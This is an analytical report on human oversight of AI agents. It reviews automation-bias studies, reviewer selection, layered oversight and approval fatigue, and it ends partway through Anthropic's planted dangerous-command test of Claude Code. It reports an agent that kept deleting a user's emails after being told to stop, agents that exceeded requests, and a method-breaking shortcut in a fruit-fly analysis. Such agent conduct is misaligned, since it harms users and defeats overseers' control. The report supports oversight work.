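Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than their motivation. Beck and colleagues offered some workers a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but it had no meaningful effect. The sum was small, and the researchers suspect that most workers were already trying. Workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate and let fewer errors through, although they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and the sceptics may also have had other qualities that make a good checker.

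Professionals can also miss obvious errors when they review work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek schoolteachers one piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teacher could calculate the fair mark, which was 8 if four answers were correct and 2 if only one was. The researchers randomly varied whether the 5 was too harsh or too lenient, and whether the teacher believed that a colleague or an AI had given it. The teacher then entered their own mark.

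When the 5 was too harsh, the teachers' marks were still about 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if the 5 came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if it came from an AI. These plain averages differ by about 14 per cent. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, region and background in a statistical model, the researchers report that the AI label widened the gap by 22 per cent. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

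Goulas and colleagues concentrate on the label, but the size of the remaining error matters at least as much for planning a review. The original mark was wrong by three points, and teachers tended to correct only part of the error. They removed roughly half of it when the mark was harsh and little more than a third when it was lenient, whoever had supposedly given it. They would have left most of the remaining error even if the mark had been attributed to a colleague.

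The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The estimates for these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the pattern is tentative, but it does not support the idea that people who are comfortable with technology make the best checkers. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers left harsh marks unchanged because they thought the AI was competent. But the researchers asked about competence only after the marking, and on average the teachers rated the human grader as more competent.

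### Clinicians with faulty advice

Medicine has produced some of the lowest catch rates. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so they caught errors more than twice as often as the inexperienced group but still missed more than half. The suggestions were simulated, and doctors might behave differently with a product they had used for a year and a patient whose history they knew.

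Training in AI has not removed the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians named the right diagnosis first in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 91 per cent for the physicians whose recommendations had no inserted errors. The 76 per cent figure includes the three cases without inserted errors, so it understates the harm in the three cases with them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the problem without eliminating it.

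NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of the physicians used the AI's recommendations, although they were not required to. Making an AI's advice optional therefore offers limited protection.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a real system, CORA, and left its errors as they were. CORA is a language model that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers with sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent with this assistance, a large benefit that must be included in any discussion of over-reliance.

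The same physicians caught few of CORA's errors. When a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases, or 65 per cent. That figure leaves out the questions that the physician had also got wrong at first. The published counts imply that there were 44 such cases, and that none of them ended with the right answer. Across all 92 cases in which CORA was wrong, the physicians therefore finished with the right answer in

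$$\frac{31}{92} \approx 34\%,$$

although working alone they had been right in 48 of the 92, or 52 per cent. They had committed themselves to an answer before seeing CORA's, so this precaution was not enough to protect them.

Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they judged that at least one citation supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so an answer that persuaded them for some other reason could have led them both to rate the citations favourably and to change their minds. Even so, a wrong conclusion is probably harder to catch when an agent attaches plausible evidence to it than when it gives a bare answer.

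Specialists sometimes do much better. In a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical AI system from Google, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5 per cent of its responses. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* concludes that cardiologists overseeing the system identified most of its fabrications and that the combination led to fewer errors overall. The cardiologists often described the fabrications as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex or mentioning a feature absent from the scan report. A doctor can check claims like these against the record, so they are more like the misread numbers that online workers caught four times in five than like a persuasive but mistaken diagnosis.

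### Rejecting advice that was right

Reviewers also reject good advice. The physicians who used CORA had 171 chances to replace their own wrong answer with a right one from the system, and they missed 61. By these counts, CORA alone would have been right in 87.5 per cent of cases, so the physicians did better with it than without it but worse than if they had accepted all its answers.

This fits the findings of Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, which is what most reviewers do. Combinations did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI. The systems in those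 experiments are now old, but newer studies suggest that people still have trouble knowing when to defer to the AI.

One cause is that people give the AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, whereas information about the patient's context did. The radiologists underweighted the predictions. They also treated the AI's opinion and their own as independent, when both may rest on the same image and so confirm each other less than two separate tests would.

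In the largest study of professionals, people followed advice both weakly and indiscriminately. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Each professional chose between the applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with a recommendation from one of two AI systems. One system ignored gender and nationality, while the other used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

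The warning made no visible difference, and the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Their choices favoured women when they worked without an AI, showed no preference when they used the fair system, and favoured men when they used the discriminatory one.

Yet participants did not follow either system closely. The conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports that they chose the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance, even when the AI rated that applicant clearly higher. The researchers interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias others might have expected. Participants overrode the fair system partly to suit their own preferences, and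 in general favoured applicants of their own nationality.

The professionals rejected a great deal of the advice, but their rejections did not target its discrimination. A high override rate can therefore look like vigilance in a compliance report even when the discrimination goes uncorrected. Gender bias is also nearly impossible to identify from a single pair of applicants, since either choice may be reasonable, and each participant saw only a dozen pairs. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

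### What warnings can do

The simplest response to the AI Act's duty on automation bias is a warning, and Vicente and Matute tested whether warnings work. In their first experiment, with 175 students, those told that 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made mistakes on 13 per cent of the samples where the AI erred. The rate was 20 per cent for students told that 80 per cent of the recommendations were correct, and 29 per cent for those told nothing. The clearest difference was between the students told about errors and those told nothing, and it emerged in the second half of the assisted phase. In that half, the two ways of presenting the same accuracy did not differ significantly.

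In the second experiment, some of the 198 people recruited online read a general warning that AI can be biased and mistaken. They were wrong on about 17 per cent of the critical samples, and the others on about 30 per cent. The third experiment tested the same warning on a new sample of 243 people. It made almost no difference while the AI was running, when the error rates were 32 per cent with the warning and 35 per cent without it. The warning did seem to help after the researchers switched the AI off. People who had read it then made the AI's mistake 15 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not read it and 6 per cent for those who had worked without the AI throughout.

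A warning is therefore worth including, because it takes little effort and did no visible harm where the AI was right. But it halved the errors in one sample and barely changed them in the next, so it is too unreliable to count on. The participants were also lay people judging coloured dots, who lost nothing by being cautious.

People can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to spot them. In the first experiment, the students who had received no information followed the AI's wrong advice most often. Yet they later estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, which was closer to the true 17 per cent than either informed group's estimate. This result supports Laux and Ruschemeier's complaint that awareness is a weak legal requirement.

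### Why a catch rate does not travel

Reviewers catch more errors when the errors contradict something they can see, when they could have done the task themselves, and when checking is quick. Experience helped the radiologists considerably. Suspicion also helps but causes more false alarms. Reviewers catch fewer errors when the fault lies in the method, when the supporting evidence looks sound, or when they are short of time. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. This is a problem for overseeing agents, because firms most want to delegate the work that takes longest to do, and that work often takes long to check.

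Experts can miss errors that appear only across many cases. According to DHInsights, the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues gave doctors information about patients whom an AI had classified by sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment did not work, and the doctors did not notice this from the patients' results. They were no better than lay people at finding the AI's classification errors.

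The figures from these studies show how far the rate can vary:

| Study | Reviewers | Type of error | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Misspelt or garbled figure | 82% |
| Beck and colleagues | Online workers | Figure that breaks a reporting rule | 31% |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | Lay people, with a warning | Wrong judgment of cell colours | 68% |
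| Chanda and colleagues | Physicians in dermatology | Wrong answer to a medical question | 34% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 46% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | Wrong rating of a mammogram | 20% |

The percentages do not measure quite the same thing. Online workers succeeded by marking a figure as wrong, while physicians had to find the right answer, and some may have rejected CORA's answer in favour of another wrong one. But the range within *Bias in the Loop* alone, where the people and the scoring stayed the same, is enough to rule out a general catch rate. A firm that tested its reviewers with misspelt names and then relied on them to find misapplied accounting rules could overestimate their catch rate by more than half.

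Another reason for caution is that errors are far more common in experiments than in most workplaces. Four of the seven figures that Beck and colleagues scored were wrong, and so were half the recommendations in one arm of the Pakistani trial. A refund agent that was wrong half the time would not last a week. Suppose instead that it gets 2 per cent of its payments wrong, and that a reviewer checks 1,000 of them with a catch rate of 80 per cent and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. The reviewer stops 16 of the 20 wrong payments and also 49 of the 980 correct ones, so the share of objections that are justified is

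$$\frac{16}{16 + 49} \approx 25\%.$$

If four in every seven payments were wrong, about 96 per cent of the same reviewer's objections would be justified. At work, where errors are rarer, three out of four objections would be mistaken, and each one would delay a customer and irritate a manager. The reviewer would probably respond by objecting less often, which would lower both the false alarm rate and the catch rate. A catch rate from an experiment full of errors is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how many errors a firm's reviewers will catch.

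## Choosing the supervisors: operators and subject-matter experts

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others, so a firm has to know which errors it is worried about before it can choose reviewers. Even expert teachers left much of the error in a wrong mark uncorrected. Supervising an agent takes three kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them. An operator knows what they asked for, a subject-matter expert can judge the method, and someone trained in how AI systems fail knows where to look for problems.

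### What each of them can see

The fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh observed shows why the differences matter. A team of biologists and computer scientists was testing agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, and one agent in effect copied a single fly's data to the rest of the group instead of first averaging each fly's speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

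A small invented example shows what the copying destroys even when the number comes out right. Suppose that when the light goes on, five flies change speed by +1, −3, +2, +6 and −1 millimetres per second. The average change is

$$\frac{1 - 3 + 2 + 6 - 1}{5} = 1,$$

and the first fly alone gives the same answer. But two of the five flies slowed down, so a scientist would hesitate to conclude that the light makes flies faster. The copied data would show five flies that all sped up by exactly 1, which looks like a very consistent effect.

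An operator who had launched this run would have seen it finish and deliver a tidy file. They could have stopped it at any moment but would have had no reason to. Only someone who knew the laboratory's rule could see that a step was missing, and even the scientists at first believed that the agent had succeeded. They had the records and the time to go back over the run because testing agents was their job. A researcher who only wanted the answer might well have accepted the file without reviewing the run.

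Catching another error that the lead researcher described takes different knowledge. To label the moments when a fly's leg is on the ground, an agent has to line up two files frame by frame. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs and the plot looks plausible, so a biologist who doesn't program could study it for a long time without seeing anything wrong. Somebody who knows how software and agents fail would check the numbering early, but might not know why each fly needs its own average.

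Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that experts are especially likely to rely too much on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language. A firm should therefore choose supervisors who are experts in the specific work the agent does.

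Experts also need colleagues. *Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026), an opinion essay, argues that professionals' expertise depends on their relations with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A confident answer from an AI may give professionals less reason to ask a colleague, and they keep learning partly through such conversations. The loss of conversation is a prediction, but seating reviewers together is easy, and a firm takes a risk when its only expert reviews cases alone.

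### When the user is also the overseer

With many agents, the person who wants the result must also oversee the work. When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because the agent would ask permission before consequential actions and they could interrupt it. According to Mitchell and colleagues, this requires users to pursue their own goal, grant permissions, check the agent's choices, judge whether each step is safe and foresee what might follow from it. In practice, users approve one prompt after another until they stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

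Besides getting tired, a user who needs a report by five o'clock has a reason not to stop the agent, because each stop delays the report. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar conflict in hiring. A manager has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness, but cannot do both well if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite extra applicants who look weaker on paper. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want the overseer to be somebody who does not benefit when the agent's output goes through.

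Complete separation would go too far, however, because the user is often the only person who knows what they meant by the request. A colleague can't easily tell whether the agent booked the right kind of hotel. A workable rule is to let users oversee an agent when its mistakes would mainly affect them, and to have somebody else check the work as well when a mistake would affect a customer, a patient or a job applicant.

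### Questions to ask before naming anyone

Passi and Singh list four conditions that help in judging whether a particular person could supervise an agent: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. Knowledge includes what the agent can do and how it fails, and observation covers its steps as well as its result. Control means directing how the agent works, for example by limiting which files it may open. Intervention means pausing, redirecting or rolling back the agent before errors compound.

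Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person would need in order to achieve it:

- Causal power means that the person's actions can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives them none, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
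- Self-control means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which exhaustion can prevent, as can a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides a university admissions system to keep out applicants of colour may have the other three and is still not an effective overseer.

The lists overlap. Knowledge and observation both contribute to epistemic access, and control and intervention are both forms of causal power. Passi and Singh's version suits agents better in one respect, because it separates directing the agent from stepping in when something goes wrong. The version by Sterz and colleagues adds the person's condition and motives, which no interface can supply. Together they give six questions:

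| Passi and Singh | Sterz and colleagues | Question about the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Epistemic access | Could they do the task without the agent, and have they seen examples of how it fails? |
| Observation | Epistemic access | Can they see the agent's steps and sources, in a form they can read in the time allowed? |
| Control | Causal power | Can they narrow the agent's permissions, or get somebody to do it the same day? |
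| Intervention | Causal power | Can they stop the agent and undo its last action, and has anyone tried? |
| Not listed | Self-control | Will they be rested, free of competing duties and busy enough to stay attentive? |
| Not listed | Fitting intentions | What does it cost them to stop the agent, and what do they gain by approving? |

The EDPS describes an algorithm that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. The advisers therefore lacked epistemic access and, in some offices, causal power.

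Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff could in theory override the system and understood it well enough to do so, but management set targets for the number of notices. Oversight lacked the condition of fitting intentions, which more training would not have supplied.

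Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They conclude that an effective overseer is someone who has this moral responsibility and fitting intentions. They warn against treating this as a legal definition, but an employer can use it as a check. If it would be unfair to blame someone for missing an error because they could not have seen or stopped it, that person is not providing effective oversight.

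The weak point is the word "sufficient". On this account, knowledge is sufficient if it is enough to achieve the purpose of oversight, and an employer cannot tell that from an interview. The questions in the table can rule a candidate out, but an employer can only find out whether the candidate catches errors by testing them. The dermatology physicians who abandoned their own right answers after reading an AI's wrong ones might have passed most of the questions.

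### One agent, three layers

One person will rarely satisfy all six questions for every kind of error, which is a reason to divide the work. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight (real-time, systemic and compliance) that can go to different people. They apply this to software that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100. Poor sound quality makes the software's transcripts less accurate, particularly for applicants whose first language is not English. A hiring manager checks whether each applicant's score is usable, a technician compares results across groups, and a compliance officer decides whether reported problems concern fairness.

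In that example, the technician and the compliance officer can stop the software, but the hiring manager can only ignore a score and assess the applicant independently. That is tolerable when nothing happens until the manager acts on the score. But an agent keeps working while someone looks for the technician, so the first person to notice a problem should be able to pause the agent.

Consider an insurer whose agent handles 400 household claims a day. The agent reads the claim and the policy, asks for missing documents and estimates the loss. It pays claims of up to £500 itself, but sends larger claims and all proposed rejections to people. Suppose that this comes to 100 cases a day. At 15 minutes each they need 25 hours of review, so if nobody reviews for more than five hours a day, the insurer needs five reviewers. It might allocate the duties like this:

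| Layer | Who | Duties | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Claims handler (operator) | Watches the agent's queue and checks that documents belong to the right claim | Pauses the agent, on one claim or on all |
| Real-time | Five loss adjusters (experts) | Decide every proposed rejection and every claim over £500 | Reverse a proposal, order a rerun, pause the agent |
| Systemic | Senior adjuster and an engineer trained in AI failures | Review a weekly sample of small payments, compare rejection rates, and retest the agent whenever its model changes | Change permissions, revoke the agent's access to the bank, suspend it |
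| Compliance | Compliance officer who reports outside the claims department | Reads complaints, checks rejections against the law and the policy terms, and confirms that the other reviews took place | Suspends the agent and has old claims reopened |

Suppose the policy covers burst pipes but not gradual leaks, and the agent starts rejecting claims as gradual leaks whenever the customer noticed the leak "a few days ago". An adjuster who knows plumbing claims overturns one such rejection and pauses the agent's work on leaks. The senior adjuster and the engineer search the previous month's files and find 12 similar rejections that other adjusters had let through. The compliance officer has those claims reopened. With real-time oversight alone, the adjuster would have corrected one claim and the other 12 would have stayed rejected.

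The insurer still has to name the person who holds each power. Passi and Singh want organisations to specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials, require a rerun, inspect its records, escalate a concern or contest an output before anyone relies on it. If a power belongs to "the team", everyone may wait for someone else to use it. The layers are roles, so one person in a small firm can fill several. But the head of claims should not also be the compliance officer if they earn a bonus for closing cases quickly.

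### Time, workload and incentives

Fifteen minutes is an average, and the right amount of time depends on the judgment each case needs. In the EDPS's example, a reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to decide whether the driver is committing an offence. Social media moderators often have to make the slower kind of judgment in seconds when they assess material that software has flagged. Some of that material is graphic violence, and moderators often have no psychological support.

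Experts also need to understand that overseeing is a different job from the one they did before. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports a study in which 12 people with marking experience in psychology or computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and some described feeling bored, useless, frustrated or stressed. One participant knew the task was to oversee the AI but said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits.

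When the participants designed their own screens, all four groups abandoned the idea of checking everything. They sorted the answers so that a reviewer could concentrate on unusual ones or on students close to failing. Two groups left out the accept button for individual tests, and one of these also separated finding errors from fixing them, so that reviewers would not return to marking.

These ideas seem sensible, but the study examined participants' experience and did not measure how many errors they caught. Some participants chose to check the answers that were easiest or most enjoyable. A firm that lets reviewers pick their cases should therefore assign some at random, or the tedious ones may go unchecked.

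Boredom also does harm. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may stop trying to understand the cases or override outputs just to feel needed. The co-design participants were happier when they could see a purpose, such as saving a student from failing unjustly. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts for long-running tasks, and rotation between different tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The insurer's five-hour limit helps in a similar way, since it leaves the adjusters part of each day for other work.

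Formal authority to override a system does little good if using it damages the operator's career. The EDPS holds that operators can exercise real influence only if they do not fear the consequences of overriding the system, and Mitchell and colleagues would remove targets that reward volume. Making people answerable for their decisions can help them concentrate, but Sterz and colleagues warn that if reviewers must file a report whenever they override an output, some will let doubtful outputs pass. The insurer could avoid this by asking for a short explanation of every override and of a random share of approvals.

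### Whether supervising erodes the skill it needs

Even a well-designed job may harm the supervisor in ways that show only after months or years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point that operators lose skills they don't use to the supervision of agents. A supervisor needs professional skill, critical attention and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. People maintain these through practice, but the agent takes over much of the work that gave them that practice. Beginners may never acquire the skill. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim rather than plans that are sound.

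There is little direct evidence of skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviews research on clinicians, found only one study that measured it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection system. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of procedures before the system was introduced and 22.4 per cent after. But the comparison was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could explain some of the difference.

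Beginners may respond differently. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and concluded that the AI training improved their later colonoscopies. The study included only six doctors, too few to be conclusive, but a tool that points out what beginners have missed may well teach them something. A prospective trial with doctors at different levels of experience, such as the one by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, is better suited to distinguishing learning from skill loss.

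These doctors were not supervising an agent; they carried out the examination themselves while a program looked for growths on the screen. Someone who approves an agent's plans does less of the task, so their skill might fade faster, but this is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of how stultifying it is to approve an agent's work. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence of how well someone can catch an agent's errors, and the accounts show boredom more clearly than lost skill, so the feedback loop is still a hypothesis.

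The remedy aimed most directly at skill loss is regular work without the agent. Suppose that the insurer's adjusters settle one in ten of their cases from scratch, and that this takes an hour instead of 15 minutes. The daily workload rises from 25 hours to

$$90 \times 0.25 + 10 \times 1 = 32.5 \text{ hours},$$

an increase of 30 per cent. That is a substantial price for protection against an effect that nobody has yet measured in this kind of work. The insurer would get something else for its money, however, because the unassisted decisions give it an independent standard to compare with the agent's. It could also start with one case in twenty. Mitchell and colleagues propose cheaper measures too, such as having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's and teaching them to notice when their attention is slipping.

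Mitchell and colleagues disagree with those who expect the problem to pass as users adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. The first argument is stronger, because rapid change shows that habits will go out of date but not that skills will fade. They accept that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, are necessary, but a tired reviewer may not read the explanation, and no screen design makes up for an excessively long shift.

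Mitchell and colleagues reject the most ambitious objection, that better-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary, because it relies on advances that nobody has demonstrated and because the law requires oversight now. A weaker objection, that a more accurate agent can be left to a less skilled supervisor, is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent while its supervisor's catch rate falls from 80 per cent to 40 per cent. In 1,000 cases, three errors get through instead of four, so the firm is slightly better off even with a much less skilled supervisor. Whether the firm should accept this depends on which errors remain. If the agent no longer makes small arithmetical slips but still occasionally misreads a policy and rejects a valid £40,000 claim, the three errors may cost more than the four did, and the adjuster who would once have recognised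 the mistake may no longer be able to.

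## Deciding where people step into an agent's work

An adjuster's knowledge protects a customer only if the adjuster sees the agent's work in time to act on it. People can step in at five points: they can set the agent's limits and instructions beforehand, approve its plan, approve single actions, watch it live, or audit the run afterwards. Stepping in earlier can prevent more harm, but the person knows less about what the agent will do.

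| Point | What the person sees | Harm they can still prevent | Time it takes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits and instructions | The task and the agent's permissions | Whatever a limit rules out | Hours at the start, then upkeep | Nobody foresaw the case, or no software enforces the instruction |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps | A wrong approach | Minutes per task | The plan omits the harmful detail, or the agent departs from it |
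| Approving single actions | One command or request | That action | Seconds each, many times a day | The person approves out of habit or cannot tell what the action will do |
| Watching live | Actions as they happen | Whatever has not happened yet | As long as the run | The agent is too fast, or attention drifts |
| Auditing afterwards | The result and the record | Repeat errors, and damage that someone can undo | Minutes to hours per run | The harm is permanent, or nobody reads the record |

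Most of the evidence comes from programming, the only field where agents are already common, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The best-documented product is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before doing either.

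### Limits and instructions

Passi and Singh call work at this point steering, and divide it into configuration and guidance. Configuration sets boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open and which outside services and how much computing time it may use. In guidance, a person shows the agent how to work within those boundaries, for example by supplying context or breaking a large job into steps. Both can apply to many runs, but somebody has to foresee what might go wrong.

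Configuration is the only control that still works if the agent disregards it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

Claude Code users often write their prohibitions in a text file called CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads as instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules in such files with the product's built-in controls. An automated count found a matching control for 16.6 per cent of the rules, and human labelling suggested a lower share. A rule such as "never commit secrets" concerns what a file contains, whereas permission rules apply to commands, file locations and web domains. A firm that has written ten prohibitions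 should therefore assume that software can enforce one or two of them at most, and should find out which ones those are.

People also hesitate to commit in advance. Yan asked 113 Americans from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that an AI reviewer passed on, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

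The people who wrote rules stopped the fewest unrequested actions, about 40 per cent, while those who decided everything stopped 60 per cent and those with the AI reviewer stopped 54 per cent. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, and does not establish why they approved so many. But an "ask" rule leaves the decision to whoever is at the screen, possibly in a hurry. An organisation gains more from this step if it assigns somebody to decide what the agent may always do and may never do.

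### The plan

A plan shows the agent's approach in ordinary language before any of it takes effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of requests for single actions. The higher rate suggests that users read the plans, but it does not measure how much more danger they catch, because someone may reject a safe plan if they prefer a different design.

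Reviewing a plan is also a good way to catch the problems that lead developers to interrupt an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Reviewers can often spot the first two problems in a plan.

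A person can't tell from an agent's plan what a command will do on a particular computer. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to clear out old build files and recompile a program. In one project, the command deletes only files that the computer can regenerate. In another, the plan would read the same, but the command runs a script with different contents and deletes the source code and its history.

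Agents also change their plans when they meet obstacles, so approving a plan is safer if the agent must stop when it deviates from the plan. Developers who had interrupted agents for exceeding the request were more likely to want such a stop (59 per cent, against 34 per cent of other developers).

### Approval fatigue

A permission prompt puts a person in the loop in the strict sense, because nothing happens until they answer. It also interrupts them constantly. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". In the accompanying survey, fewer than half of the respondents who answered questions about prompts said they read them carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this kind of carelessness.

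Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily review its actions carefully. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among other developers the figure was 67 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. This matters because an action can do harm that never shows up in the code, as when the agent reads a password file. Approval without close review was also more common among developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents (70 per cent) than among those who did not (43 per cent). Those who knew may use agents more, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

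Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 per cent have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can make a computer do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had let actions through automatically in 80 of these, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, for instance because it named a script without showing what the script would do.

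Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, but this figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully they review them. If three requests in a hundred deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Measuring what share of dangerous requests users catch requires knowing which requests are dangerous.

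### One planted command

Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers stopped it 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic's automated check, given the same commands, blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

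Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped, from which the full picture follows:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the software could stop a command, the combined catch rate would be

$$\frac{937 + 6}{1053} \approx 89.6\%,$$

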